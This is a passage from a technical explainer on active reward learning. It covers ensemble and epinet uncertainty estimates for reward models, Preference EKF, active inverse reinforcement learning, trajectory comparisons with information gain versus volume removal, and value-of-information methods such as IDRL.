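Here base is an ordinary large network, φ(x) is a set of features from inside it (typically its last hidden layer), and z is a random input called the epistemic index. Each value of z gives a different member. The two small networks that read z form the "epinet", and training them does not change the base network. The base network runs once per input, and each further member then takes very little extra computation. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, an epinet made better joint predictions (predictions about several labels at once) than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks.

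A simple version uses a numbered set of heads. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) added 100 trained heads, each paired with a fixed random one, to a language model with nine billion parameters, which increased the model's size by less than 5%.

The designer still has to choose how large the fixed functions are. If they are too small, the heads may agree by default, and if they are too large, it takes many labels to make the heads agree. If the base network gives two answers the same features, each head also gives them the same score, so disagreement between the heads cannot reveal that the answers differ.

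### The failure on summaries in 2022

By 2022, ensembles had generally worked well for active learning, including on simulated robots and Atari games. But Gleave and Irving tried them on a language reward model and found no benefit.

Every ensemble member started as a copy of one pretrained language model with 417 million parameters, with its last layer replaced by a random one that outputs a reward. The whole network was then fine-tuned on human comparisons of summaries, using the coin-flip weights described above. For each new label, the system drew 16 candidates from the recorded comparisons and picked the one with the highest score, until it had 4,096 labels. All experiments used five random seeds.

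Neither uncertainty sampling, ensemble variance nor Thompson sampling significantly beat random selection at 1,024 or 4,096 labels. The result was the same on Reddit posts like those in training and on news articles, which were new to the model.

The paper's explanation for the uncertainty sampling result was that aleatoric uncertainty varied a lot between comparisons and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic part. Even after training on the full set of comparisons, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with the human choice on only about 62% of new ones. Guessing gives 50%, which also leaves little room for any rule to show an advantage. Drawing only 16 candidates limited the rules further, since such a draw would include a comparison from the most useful 1% of the pool only 15% of the time.

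Variance is supposed to be unaffected by aleatoric noise, so its failure needed another explanation. Either the uncertainty estimate was bad, or the selection rule used it badly, or all the comparisons in the pool were about equally informative, in which case no rule could have an advantage. To test the estimate by itself, Gleave and Irving built an oracle labeller by training a reward model on all the human comparisons and treating its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, with labels drawn at random according to those probabilities. Real annotators give only a single answer per comparison, but the oracle's underlying probabilities are known. Gleave and Irving could therefore measure how wrong the ensemble was about each comparison (using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are)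 and check whether its members disagreed most where it was most wrong.

The ensemble's variance tracked the true error only weakly. The rank correlation between them rose slightly with ensemble size, from about 0.25 with 3 members to a maximum of 0.36 with 42. By the paper's calculation, the variance explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The bootstrap made no significant difference. The researchers extrapolated the trend and thought that thousands of members might be enough.

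They suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because all were fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, which also keeps the members similar. If that is right, fine-tuning and active learning, which are both meant to save labels, work against each other. They suggested pretraining several smaller language models separately, but didn't test this.

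The oracle experiment points to a poor estimate as the most likely cause, but it can't rule out that the fixed pool lacked the most informative pairs. Summarisation was also the only task tested.

### Were the members too alike?

Irving soon co-authored a paper with the opposite result, *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2022). It used BERT, a language model with just over 100 million parameters, on a standard set of text-classification tasks. At each step the system scored 40 candidates and trained on the 4 highest. With an epinet and scores based on either variance or information gain, it needed half as many labels to match a carefully tuned model trained on the full data. An epinet trained on randomly chosen examples did much worse, so the choice of examples mattered as well as the architecture. Ensembles and dropout also saved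 labels, but needed more computation. Systems that chose examples by entropy or margin, which don't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, never matched the tuned model on one of the main tasks.

All of these members started from the same pretrained BERT, so a shared origin can't by itself explain the failure on summaries. Noisy labels may have mattered more, because people often disagree about which of two summaries is better, whereas they usually agree on whether one sentence follows from another.

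There is direct evidence that shared training makes ensemble members alike. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small language models that shared their training up to some point and then continued separately. The later the models branched, the less they disagreed, and the decline followed a power law. Reward models that branch only at fine-tuning share nearly all of their training.

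They also measured how much error an ensemble fails to detect. Averaging the members' predictions removes the part of the error on which they differ, but no measure of disagreement can detect an error that they all make. Both parts shrink as models grow. A tenfold increase in size reduces the disagreement by roughly 17% to 37%, depending on the model family, and reduces the shared error by a larger percentage. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of the total error, which is mildly encouraging for large reward models. However, the experiments tested how well models predict the next piece of text, and nobody knows whether the same rates hold for predicting human preferences.

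*RewardUQ* (2026) compares common ensemble and Bayesian estimators for language reward models. Model size and starting weights affected the results most. Most earlier work started from generic pretrained models and would have done better with a model already tuned for scoring answers. This seems to conflict with the explanation from 2022, because ensemble members that start from a finished reward model have even more in common. But the comparison scores estimators on accuracy as well as on the quality of their uncertainty estimates, so the better starting point may have helped mostly with accuracy.

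### Preference EKF

Zhou and Biyik returned to the posterior itself and made it small enough to track. Their method, Preference EKF, relies on the observation that a network can usually learn a task by changing its parameters along far fewer directions than it has parameters. Their standard reward model has two hidden layers of 64 units, which gives it 5,377 parameters when it takes the 17 inputs from a simulated running robot. A normal distribution over all of these parameters needs a covariance matrix with about 29 million entries, compared with 40,000 for a distribution over 200 directions.

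To find the directions, they train the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons and save 200 snapshots of its weights along the way. A singular value decomposition, which extracts the main directions in which the snapshots vary, then supplies a matrix A, and

all parameters = A z + final snapshot

where z is a list of 200 numbers. From then on, only z changes. The system keeps a mean and a covariance matrix Σ for z and updates them after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that engineers have long used to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Write p for the predicted probability that A wins, and y for the answer (1 if A wins, 0 if B does). The update is

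H = p(1 − p) × (gradient of r(A) − gradient of r(B))

K = Σ Hᵀ / (H Σ Hᵀ + V)

new mean = old mean + K (y − p)

new Σ = Σ − K H Σ

H is how much the prediction would change with a small step in each direction, and V, set to 0.07, allows for noise in the answers. The gain K determines how far an answer moves the mean.

With a single direction, a starting variance of 1 and a gradient difference of 2, an answer to a 50/50 question moves the mean by 0.78 and cuts the variance to 0.22. If the system gave one answer a 95% probability, getting that answer moves the mean by only 0.06 and cuts the variance to 0.89. Getting the other answer moves the mean by 1.14. The system can discard each answer after the update, whereas an ensemble has to retrain on everything collected so far. To choose the next question, the system draws 100 values of z from the normal distribution, turns them into 100 reward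 models and computes the information gain.

Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour from simulated robots that run, twirl a pen or steer through a maze. In each run, simulated annotators answered 60 questions about clips of 50 steps and got roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong. Zhou and Biyik compared the method with four other estimators: an ensemble of five, dropout, a Laplace approximation (which fits a normal distribution around one trained network), and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slow but accurate sampling method that they applied only to the last layer. They scored each estimator by how well the reward model predicted answers to new comparisons, averaged over the run.

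| Estimator | Gain from choosing questions over random ones | Lead of active Preference EKF over the active version |
|---|---|---|
| Preference EKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | n/a |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

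Preference EKF learned the most from its labels, though its lead over MCMC was not statistically significant. It was by far the fastest method, taking 12 minutes against 780 for MCMC. Choosing questions actively rather than at random helped the ensemble most and Preference EKF very little. By these figures, Preference EKF with random questions still beats the ensemble with chosen ones by about 0.04. Most of its advantage therefore comes from how it learns from a small number of labels, perhaps because 200 directions leave less room for overfitting.

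The calibration results are weaker evidence, since they come from a single task with three seeds. Preference EKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods and the second-lowest Brier score, behind the active ensemble. Both metrics measure how far the predicted probabilities are from annotators' answers.

When crowd-sourced human labels replaced simulated ones, no method did well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to the mixture of annotators. A normal distribution has one peak, so it can't represent a crowd in which half want the glass in the cupboard and half want it on the table. This can't fully explain the result, because the ensemble isn't restricted to one peak and it gained nothing from choosing questions either. Policies trained on the reward models learned from simulated labels performed about equally well regardless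 of the estimator. Zhou and Biyik leave open whether the method would work for reward models the size of a modern language model.

### Testing an estimator separately from the rule

When active learning fails, the accuracy curve alone doesn't show whether the estimator or the rule caused the failure. Three checks test the estimator directly.

**Rank correlation with error** is the oracle test described above, which compares the ranking of queries by estimated uncertainty with their ranking by true error. A correlation of 1 means the estimator ranks the queries in exact order of error, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The test requires knowing the true probabilities, so the labels have to come from a simulation or another model.

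A reward model is calibrated if, among comparisons where it gives one option about a 70% chance of winning, that option wins about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequencies. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the answer, counted as 1 or 0. Both work with real human labels.

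Good calibration is not enough, however. A reward model that predicts 50% for every comparison is useless, yet its calibration error is zero if the clips appear in random order. The ensemble in the summarisation experiments gave well-calibrated probabilities, but its variance was a poor guide to its errors. Calibration tests the averaged prediction, which mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty.

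*RewardUQ* therefore also tests the uncertainty range. Each answer gets an interval around its predicted reward, and a comparison counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. One can then count how many confident predictions are right and how many are wrong. A separate measure records how far the observed frequencies fall outside the predicted bounds. Extremely wide bounds would always pass that check, so the number of confident and correct predictions matters too.

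**Duplicated items.** Osband and colleagues proposed in 2021 to judge estimators by their joint predictions, and the simplest case is two labels for the same item. In the previous section's example, the members predicted 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05 for the disputed pair of clips, and all predicted 0.5 for the tied pair. Both averages are 0.5, but the members' predictions imply that two people with the same preferences, answering independently, will agree 90.5% of the time on the disputed pair (0.95² + 0.05²) and 50% of the time on the tied one. Asking some questions twice tests these predicted rates of agreement.

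One can also test an estimator by placing copies of a question in the pool, having an annotator answer some of them, and checking whether the uncertainty about the rest falls. Reweighting the four ensemble members by how well they predicted each answer reduces the variance on the disputed pair from 0.2025 to 0.038 after one answer, and to 0.002 after a second answer that agrees with the first. A good estimator should show a similar drop. If its uncertainty about the remaining copies stays high after many consistent answers, the system will keep asking people a question they have already settled.

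## Asking about states, actions or pairs of trajectories

The rules and estimators described so far mostly deal with comparisons between two clips, but a system can also ask what the robot should do in a single state, request a whole demonstration, or show one clip and ask where it goes wrong. These formats differ in how informative the answers can be and how hard they are for a person to give.

### Asking for the right action in one state

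Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. If the owner of the tidying robot steers it around a vase, reward functions that penalise broken vases become more probable. Experts make mistakes, so the usual assumption is only that they choose better actions more often:

P(expert picks a in state s) = exp(η Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(η Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and η is the expert's reliability. With two actions and η = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model applied to returns instead of clip scores.

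Normally the expert decides what to demonstrate and may cover the same easy situations many times. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the state instead. Starting from a few demonstrations, it goes through these steps:

1. Sample a set of reward functions according to how probable each is given the demonstrations so far.
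2. Compute the best policy for each sampled reward function.
3. Measure, for every state, how much these policies disagree about the action.
4. Ask the expert for the action in the state with the most disagreement.
5. Add the answer to the demonstrations and return to step 1.

For step 3, they divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and count how many of the sampled policies give an action a probability in each bin. If μ(a, k) is the share of policies in bin k, the score of a state is

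H(s) = −(1 / number of actions) Σₐ Σₖ μ(a, k) log₂ μ(a, k)

The score is 0 if all the policies agree, and 1 bit if half of them always go left and the other half always go right.

The score concerns actions because uncertainty about rewards doesn't always matter for behaviour. In a corridor with only one way to go, the expert makes the same move under every reward function, so asking about that move reveals nothing about the rewards, however uncertain they are.

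Lopes and colleagues illustrated the method with an agent on a line of 21 positions from −1 to 1, which had to find the peak of a curve, located at 0.15. The first demonstrations covered only the three positions at each end. The learner then asked which way to move at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which is close to bisection. After those four answers, the sampled policies agreed. Melo and Lopes later developed the connection with binary search into a separate algorithm in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013).

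The savings depended on how much an answer about one state reveals about others. In a grid of 15 × 15 cells where only the position of the goal was unknown, the method needed about a third as many demonstrated actions as random selection to reach the same error. In a 10 × 10 grid where every cell had its own unrelated reward, it had no apparent advantage. Knowing the best action in one cell of that grid helps little in predicting it elsewhere, so the order of the questions hardly matters. Reward models for real tasks presumably fall between these extremes, since a neural network generalises from labelled clips to similar ones.

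The method also needs a lot of computation, because it has to find an optimal policy for every reward function it evaluates. On a grid of just 100 cells, the full sampling method did this about 12,000 times. A version that samples only around the most probable reward function did it about 70 times.

### Asking where a mistake would be costly

Disagreement about the action says nothing about what a wrong action would cost. Suppose the tidying robot faces two decisions:

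- **Passing the table.** Half of the sampled reward functions favour the left side and half the right. Choosing the wrong side costs 0.1 points of return.
- **Carrying a hot pan across the rug.** This is the best route under 90% of the sampled reward functions. Under the other 10%, it costs 10 points.

The entropy is 1 bit for the table and 0.47 bits for the pan, so the rule above selects the question about the table, where a mistake hardly matters.

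Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the state by its potential loss instead. They take the policy that is optimal under the most probable reward function and compute, for each sampled reward function R,

loss(s, R) = best achievable return from s under R − return of the current policy from s under R

The system sorts these losses and takes a high percentile, such as the 95th, known in finance as the value at risk. In the example, this value is 0.1 for the table and 10 for the pan, so the system asks about the pan.

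In simulated 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, this rule reduced the loss faster than the entropy rule or random selection. It beat random selection by the most where informative states were rare. In one grid with barriers, random selection needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as this rule to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. Brown and colleagues also asked for a different kind of feedback in grids full of varied features and rewards. The gain there was modest, which they think is because a random question in such grids is usually informative too.

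The system can also stop asking once the value at risk in every state falls below a threshold, such as 5% of the best achievable return. Brown and colleagues tried a similar bound on a simulated robot that learned where to put a vase on a cluttered table. A single demonstration doesn't show whether the vase belongs in the middle of the table, next to a particular object or anywhere at all. The robot considered 50 random arrangements of the table and asked about the riskiest. The estimated bound tightened with more demonstrations and stayed above the actual worst placement error. A program that knew the true reward function provided the demonstrations, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would work with human teachers.

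### Asking for a critique

People may find it hard to name the right action in a state shown without context, and may not even know what actions the robot can take. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018), the robot therefore shows a trajectory and asks a person to mark where it changes from good to bad or back. In the paper's grid experiments, an annotator had to mark only two points on average to label all eight actions in a trajectory.

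The system treats an action marked as good as one the expert would choose, with the probability given by the formula for P above. An action marked as bad has a probability of 1 minus that. The system predicts how the annotator would mark each candidate trajectory and estimates how much those labels would change its distribution over reward functions. It takes the candidates from the optimal policies of sampled reward functions. If it instead built a trajectory from the most informative single actions, the robot might wander back and forth in a way that nobody could sensibly judge.

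Labelling an action "bad" usually provides less information than demonstrating the right one. If four actions are equally likely to be the best, a demonstration provides 2 bits, while learning that one action is wrong provides only 0.42 bits. Consistent with this, Lopes and colleagues' method, given eight demonstrated actions per round, did better per round than critiques in most of the tests, although critiques caught up later. Critiques did better when Cui and Niekum counted marking one point as the same effort as demonstrating one action. They assumed that the effort was equal, since a program provided all the answers.

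Choosing a critique by information gain was also very slow. Brown and colleagues measured 866 seconds (about 14 minutes) per question on 8 × 8 grids, compared with 0.01 seconds for their own rule, which starts the robot in the riskiest state and lets it follow its current policy. The robot learned somewhat more from each question chosen by information gain, but few annotators would wait that long between questions.

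### Asking for a whole demonstration

In driving, a single action covers a fraction of a second, and it is more natural to drive for a while in a simulator than to label a collection of unrelated moments. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the system choose only the starting state, and the expert then demonstrates from there. They score each start by its information gain, with the whole demonstration as the answer:

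information gain(start) = average of [log p(demonstration | r) − log p(demonstration)]

To compute it, they sample 20 reward functions, simulate two expert demonstrations under each, and measure how much more probable each demonstration is under the reward function that produced it than on average over all 20. A start scores well if different reward functions lead to recognisably different routes.

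They tested this on a 6 × 6 grid with a goal worth 100 points and three types of terrain (water, mud and lava), each with an unknown penalty. One corner was a "jail" that the agent could enter but never leave. Choosing starts by information gain left less uncertainty about the rewards than choosing them at random, and led to better policies. The same was true on a 7 × 7 grid with a random reward in every cell.

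Two entropy-based rules did worse. One adds up how unpredictable the expert's actions are along the route, and on the first grid it selected only demonstrations that start in the jail. All actions are equally good there, so the expert's moves are unpredictable but carry no information. Uncertainty sampling fails in the same way on the tied pair of clips. The other rule selected states where the value of Q was uncertain. It beat random selection on the first grid for a while, then fell behind because it kept selecting states whose uncertainty no demonstration could remove.

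Lopes and colleagues' score would avoid the jail if every sampled policy gave all the actions there the same probability. But Bajgar and colleagues point out a related weakness. If two actions are equally good under the true reward function, the sampled reward functions can keep slightly favouring one or the other. The policies then continue to differ, and the learner may go on asking after it has plenty of data.

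A whole demonstration was more useful than one action from a single state, but less useful than the same number of actions from separately chosen states. On the grid with three terrains, a whole demonstration was only slightly more useful than a single action, because nearly all of the information came from one decision, such as whether to walk through the mud. The better format therefore depends on how much effort a continuous demonstration takes compared with a series of isolated answers. The grids had only 36 and 49 cells, and the experts were again simulated.

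*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects information gain with the quality of the learned policy. In some states, the policy's action is probably about right but has a significant chance of being much worse than some alternative. The expert would choose that alternative more often if it really were better, so the expert's answer is evidence about whether it is. Asking about such a state therefore has a guaranteed minimum expected information gain.

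### Comparing two trajectories

All the demonstration methods need an expert who can perform the task or at least name the right action. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, studied tasks where this is difficult, such as controlling an arm with many joints or performing an aggressive driving manoeuvre. They also doubted that people could say what numerical reward a trajectory deserves. They instead generated two trajectories at a time that the robot could physically carry out, and asked a person which was better.

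It assumes that the reward is linear in a few features chosen by the designer:

R(trajectory) = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

For a car, the features might be its speed and its distance from other cars. The designer supplies the features and the system learns only the weights w, which takes far less data than training a neural network. But no answer can teach the system about a feature the designer left out.

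With two features, we can work through the learning by hand. Suppose the tidying robot's reward increases with speed and with clearance, the distance it keeps from fragile objects. We can then write the weights as (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is an unknown angle between 0° and 90°. Only speed matters at 0°, and only clearance matters at 90°. We also assume that the owner never makes an error.

Trajectory A is faster and B has more clearance. The owner prefers A if

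tan θ < (speed advantage of A) / (clearance advantage of B)

The system can therefore place the dividing line at any angle it likes by adjusting the two trajectories. If the true angle is 30°, the best questions go as follows:

| Question | Speed advantage of A per unit of clearance | Dividing line | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 45° | A | 0° to 45° |
| 2 | 0.41 | 22.5° | B | 22.5° to 45° |
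| 3 | 0.67 | 33.8° | A | 22.5° to 33.8° |
| 4 | 0.53 | 28.1° | B | 28.1° to 33.8° |
| 5 | 0.60 | 30.9° | A | 28.1° to 30.9° |

Each answer halves the range, so five answers reduce it from 90° to 2.8°. An answer gives no information if the question's dividing line lies outside the range. For example, if A is faster and has more clearance, the owner prefers A whatever the angle. If the feature differences point in random directions, half of all questions are useless from the start, and once the range is down to 2.8°, only 1 in 64 would narrow it further. Random selection therefore does worse as learning proceeds, like random guessing in the number game used to illustrate query by committee.

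In a simulated driving task, Sadigh and colleagues found that their system approached the true reward function faster than versions that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate new trajectories. Generating each question takes time, so Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed approximations for producing several at once.

### Volume removal and its flaw

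With more than two features, the possible weights fill a volume instead of a range of angles, and each error-free answer rules out part of that volume. Sadigh and colleagues' acquisition function, volume removal, selects the question expected to remove the most volume.

When answers are noisy, no answer rules out any weights completely. Instead, every candidate loses the share of its probability that it had assigned to the other answer. Let p̄ be the average predicted probability that A wins. If A wins, the answer removes 1 − p̄ of the total, and if B wins, it removes p̄. The expected removal is therefore

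p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

The volume removal score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the average prediction, p̄, is 0.5. But if A and B are the same trajectory, every candidate predicts 0.5, so the question gets the maximum score even though its answer provides no information. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that this holds for any number of identical options. Volume removal depends only on the average prediction, so for a choice between two trajectories it is equivalent to uncertainty sampling.

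Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues say this is because the search for the best question tends to stop at a local optimum before it finds the useless global one. Even when the two trajectories in a question differ, they can be nearly impossible to tell apart. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. With volume removal, the robot may ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better. A perfect annotator's answer would halve the range, but a real annotator can't see the difference.

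### How information gain favours easier questions

Information gain is the system's uncertainty about the answer minus the annotator's expected uncertainty. When the two trajectories are identical, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the gain is 0, the lowest possible score.

The two-feature example illustrates the difference if the owner's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. Take the first question, where A is faster and B has more clearance by the same amount, and vary that amount:

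| Difference in each feature | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical trajectories) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.78 |

The dividing line is at 45° in the last two rows, and all three questions score the same under volume removal. Information gain is highest for the question with the largest difference, because most owners would have a clear favourite. The gain is still less than one bit because an owner with an angle close to 45° would hesitate.

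Information gain needs no separate term for how easy a question is to answer, and its computation grows in the same way as for volume removal. But the score is only as good as the assumed model of human choice, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. If people find two trajectories hard to compare for a reason the model ignores, such as a poor camera angle, information gain won't avoid asking about that pair.

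Choosing the best next question each time, without planning ahead, also has a guarantee if the questions come from a fixed finite set. Asking log(1/ε) times as many questions as the best possible sequence contains provides at least 1 − ε of that sequence's information. Three times as many questions therefore provide at least 95%.

The system can also subtract a penalty for asking a question from the question's information gain, with both on the same scale. Bıyık and colleagues proved that it should stop asking exactly when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so later questions can't be expected to do better than the best one available now.

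They compared two acquisition functions, information gain and volume removal, in four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. For each task they drew 100 random sets of true weights and chose questions from 500,000 candidates. In all four tasks, information gain came closer to the true weights with the same number of questions. The simulated annotators also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially early on. Allowing "about equal" as an answer helped volume removal, because pairs of identical trajectories then no longer got the top score, but it still learned more slowly than information gain.

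A user study supported these results. Fifteen participants took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve worked with a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in mixed order and without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that they couldn't tell apart. At the end, participants in the simulations saw one trajectory based on each learned reward function and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

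In the simulations, the annotators followed the same choice model that the acquisition function assumed. This match favours information gain. The human study doesn't have this problem, but it compared information gain only with volume removal, so it doesn't show how many questions either method would save compared with random selection.

### Bits and effort

The number of possible answers puts a ceiling on the information in one answer. With n possible answers, it is log₂ n bits:

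| Format | Most bits per answer | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a state from 1 to 10 | 3.3 | Look at one state and keep to a consistent scale |
| Action in one state, four choices | 2 | Know the right move out of context |
| Demonstration of nine steps, four choices each | 18 | Perform the task |
| Critique of eight steps | 8 | Watch one trajectory and mark where it changes |
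| Comparison of two clips | 1 | Watch both and pick one |
| Ranking of five clips | 6.9 | Watch five and sort them |

Actual answers contain much less information. A demonstration step that every candidate reward function predicts adds none, and a comparison with a 5% chance of error provides at most 0.71 bits.

Ratings lose more information to human inconsistency than other queries do. Suppose the true rewards of different states follow a normal distribution, and a person's ratings of the same state vary just as widely. One rating then provides only half a bit, however fine the scale. Unlike comparisons, though, ratings can reveal the absolute level of the reward. A single state may also show too little for a person to judge. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested comparisons of single frames against comparisons of short clips.

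Rankings reduce viewing time more than they reduce thinking. Sorting five clips takes up to seven comparisons, so the person makes about as many decisions per bit of information as with separate pairs, but watches only five clips instead of the 14 in seven separate pairs.

Demonstrations have the most potential, but people can judge some behaviours that they can't demonstrate, such as the many-jointed robot's backflip. Even when people can demonstrate a behaviour, their demonstrations may be misleading. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. A car that learned only from their demonstrations would drive more aggressively than they want, whereas comparisons would give them a chance to correct it.

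Each comparison gives little information. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call it very inefficient to learn a continuous function of many dimensions from yes-or-no answers, and propose using both demonstrations and comparisons. The 2020 paper proves that demonstrations should come first if the person decides what to demonstrate. The person would give the same demonstration before or after the comparisons, but the system can choose better comparisons once it has seen the demonstration. In the two-feature example, if a demonstration shows that θ is probably between 20° and 40°, the first comparison can divide the range near 30° instead of at 45°.

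The system can also choose the format as it goes along. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) computes information gain on a common scale for several formats, including demonstrations, comparisons and corrections, and picks the best question of any type. A designer can add penalties to steer the choice towards formats that suit the robot's users. Suppose a comparison provides 0.7 bits and takes 4 seconds, while a demonstration provides 5 bits and takes a minute. The system would choose the demonstration if it considered only information per question, but the comparison provides about twice as much information per second.

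## Choosing questions that improve the policy

Much of the information about a reward function has no effect on what the agent ends up doing, but comparing formats by bits per second treats all of it as equally useful. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that gathers food for a person. The robot has time for only four moves, walls block some paths, and it can ask the person to rate any of four foods: a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. More food is always better, so there are two sensible routes. Both collect the cherry, then one continues to the apple and the other to the corn. Neither reaches the pear. The robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn to choose a route, but rules designed to learn the whole reward function ask about all four foods.

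An error about the pear is harmless here, but some errors about behaviour that a sensible policy would avoid can do harm. If the tidying robot's reward model rated smashed vases highly enough, the best policy under that model would smash vases, so a question about them would be well worth asking.

### The value of an answer

Decision theory has a measure for the usefulness of a question, the value of information:

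value of information = expected return of the best policy after the answer − expected return of the best policy now

Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, apply this to recommender systems, where the "policy" is just the choice of an item to recommend. They object to choosing questions by information gain because often only a small part of the information is relevant to the decision. According to *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013, first published in 1999), new knowledge can change a decision in two ways. It can reveal that an option that looked inferior is the best, or that the apparent best is worse than the runner-up, so an answer that can do neither has no value.

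Suppose that every food in the example has an expected rating of 10, so each route has an expected return of 20. The variance of the rating is 9 for the cherry and pear, and 1 for the apple and corn. We also assume that the ratings are independent and normally distributed, and that the person's answers are exact.

Uncertainty sampling selects a question about the cherry or the pear, because their variance is highest. A cherry rating of 16 would raise the return of both routes by 6, and a pear rating would change neither, so neither question helps the robot choose a route. If the apple were rated 11, the robot would go to the apple for a return of 21. If it were rated 9, the robot would go to the corn for an expected return that is still 20. Averaged over all possible apple ratings, the best route has an expected return of 20.40.

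| Question | Variance of the rating | Variance of the difference between the routes, after the answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Pear | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Apple | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Corn | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

An error-free comparison of the apple with the corn would be worth 0.56, as much as both ratings together, because it would show which food to choose, even though it wouldn't show how good either one is.

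### Why it is costly to compute

With two routes, we can easily see which is better after each answer. For a simulated robot with many joints, finding the best policy takes a full training run for each possible answer. An ordinary run in Lindner and colleagues' largest experiments took roughly 20 hours. At that rate, choosing one question from the earlier pool of 10,000 comparisons would take about 45 years on one graphics processor.

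Even without retraining, the search can be too slow. A catalogue of a million items has about 500 billion pairs, and the time to score one pair grows with the size of the catalogue. Vendrov and colleagues therefore let the items' attributes vary continuously, improve the question by gradient ascent, and then replace the resulting imaginary items with the nearest real ones. They also describe an older shortcut that starts with any two items, works out what to recommend after each answer, and uses those two recommendations as the next question. If answers contain no errors, this never lowers the value of information, so it is enough to compare options that might turn out to be the best.

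*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) narrows the problem to comparing two actions in the agent's current state s:

value of information = P(a₁ preferred) × V(s | a₁ preferred) + P(a₂ preferred) × V(s | a₂ preferred) − V(s)

V(s) is the expected return from s when the agent acts optimally, and the formula assumes that the learned action values already describe optimal behaviour.

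Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2015) introduced expected policy divergence as a substitute for the value of information that is easier to calculate. For each candidate question, it assumes an optimistic answer, updates the policy and measures how far the policy moves. They tested their methods on robot grasping and on swinging up a real pendulum. Expected policy divergence still requires a policy update for each candidate question, and a large change isn't necessarily an improvement. For example, switching between two equally good routes changes the policy a lot without improving it.

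Wilde, Kulic and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, avoid retraining by preparing a set of candidate reward functions and the best policy for each. They ask the person to compare the two policies with the highest score on

P(r₁) × P(r₂) × (loss of policy 1 under r₂ + loss of policy 2 under r₁)

In their simulations, this method converged faster than an entropy rule, and its questions were easier to answer. The method did less well when Lindner and colleagues tried it, and they couldn't find out why because the original code wasn't public.

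Questions can also be chosen for information gain about behaviour rather than about the exact reward function. Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. For example, doubling all the rewards leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) therefore proposes learning only the differences between reward functions that affect behaviour, and skipping questions that only distinguish between equivalent functions.

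### Information directed reward learning

Information directed reward learning (IDRL), the method that Lindner and colleagues propose, measures information about the difference in return between two policies. It works as follows:

1. Draw several reward functions according to how probable each is given the labels so far, and train a policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. For every pair of candidates, compute how uncertain the difference in their returns is, and pick the most uncertain pair.
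3. For every question in the pool, compute how uncertain that difference would still be after the answer, and ask the question that leaves the least uncertainty.
4. Update the reward model and, at intervals, the candidate policies. Then return to step 2.
5. When the labels run out, train the final policy on the average of the reward functions that remain plausible.

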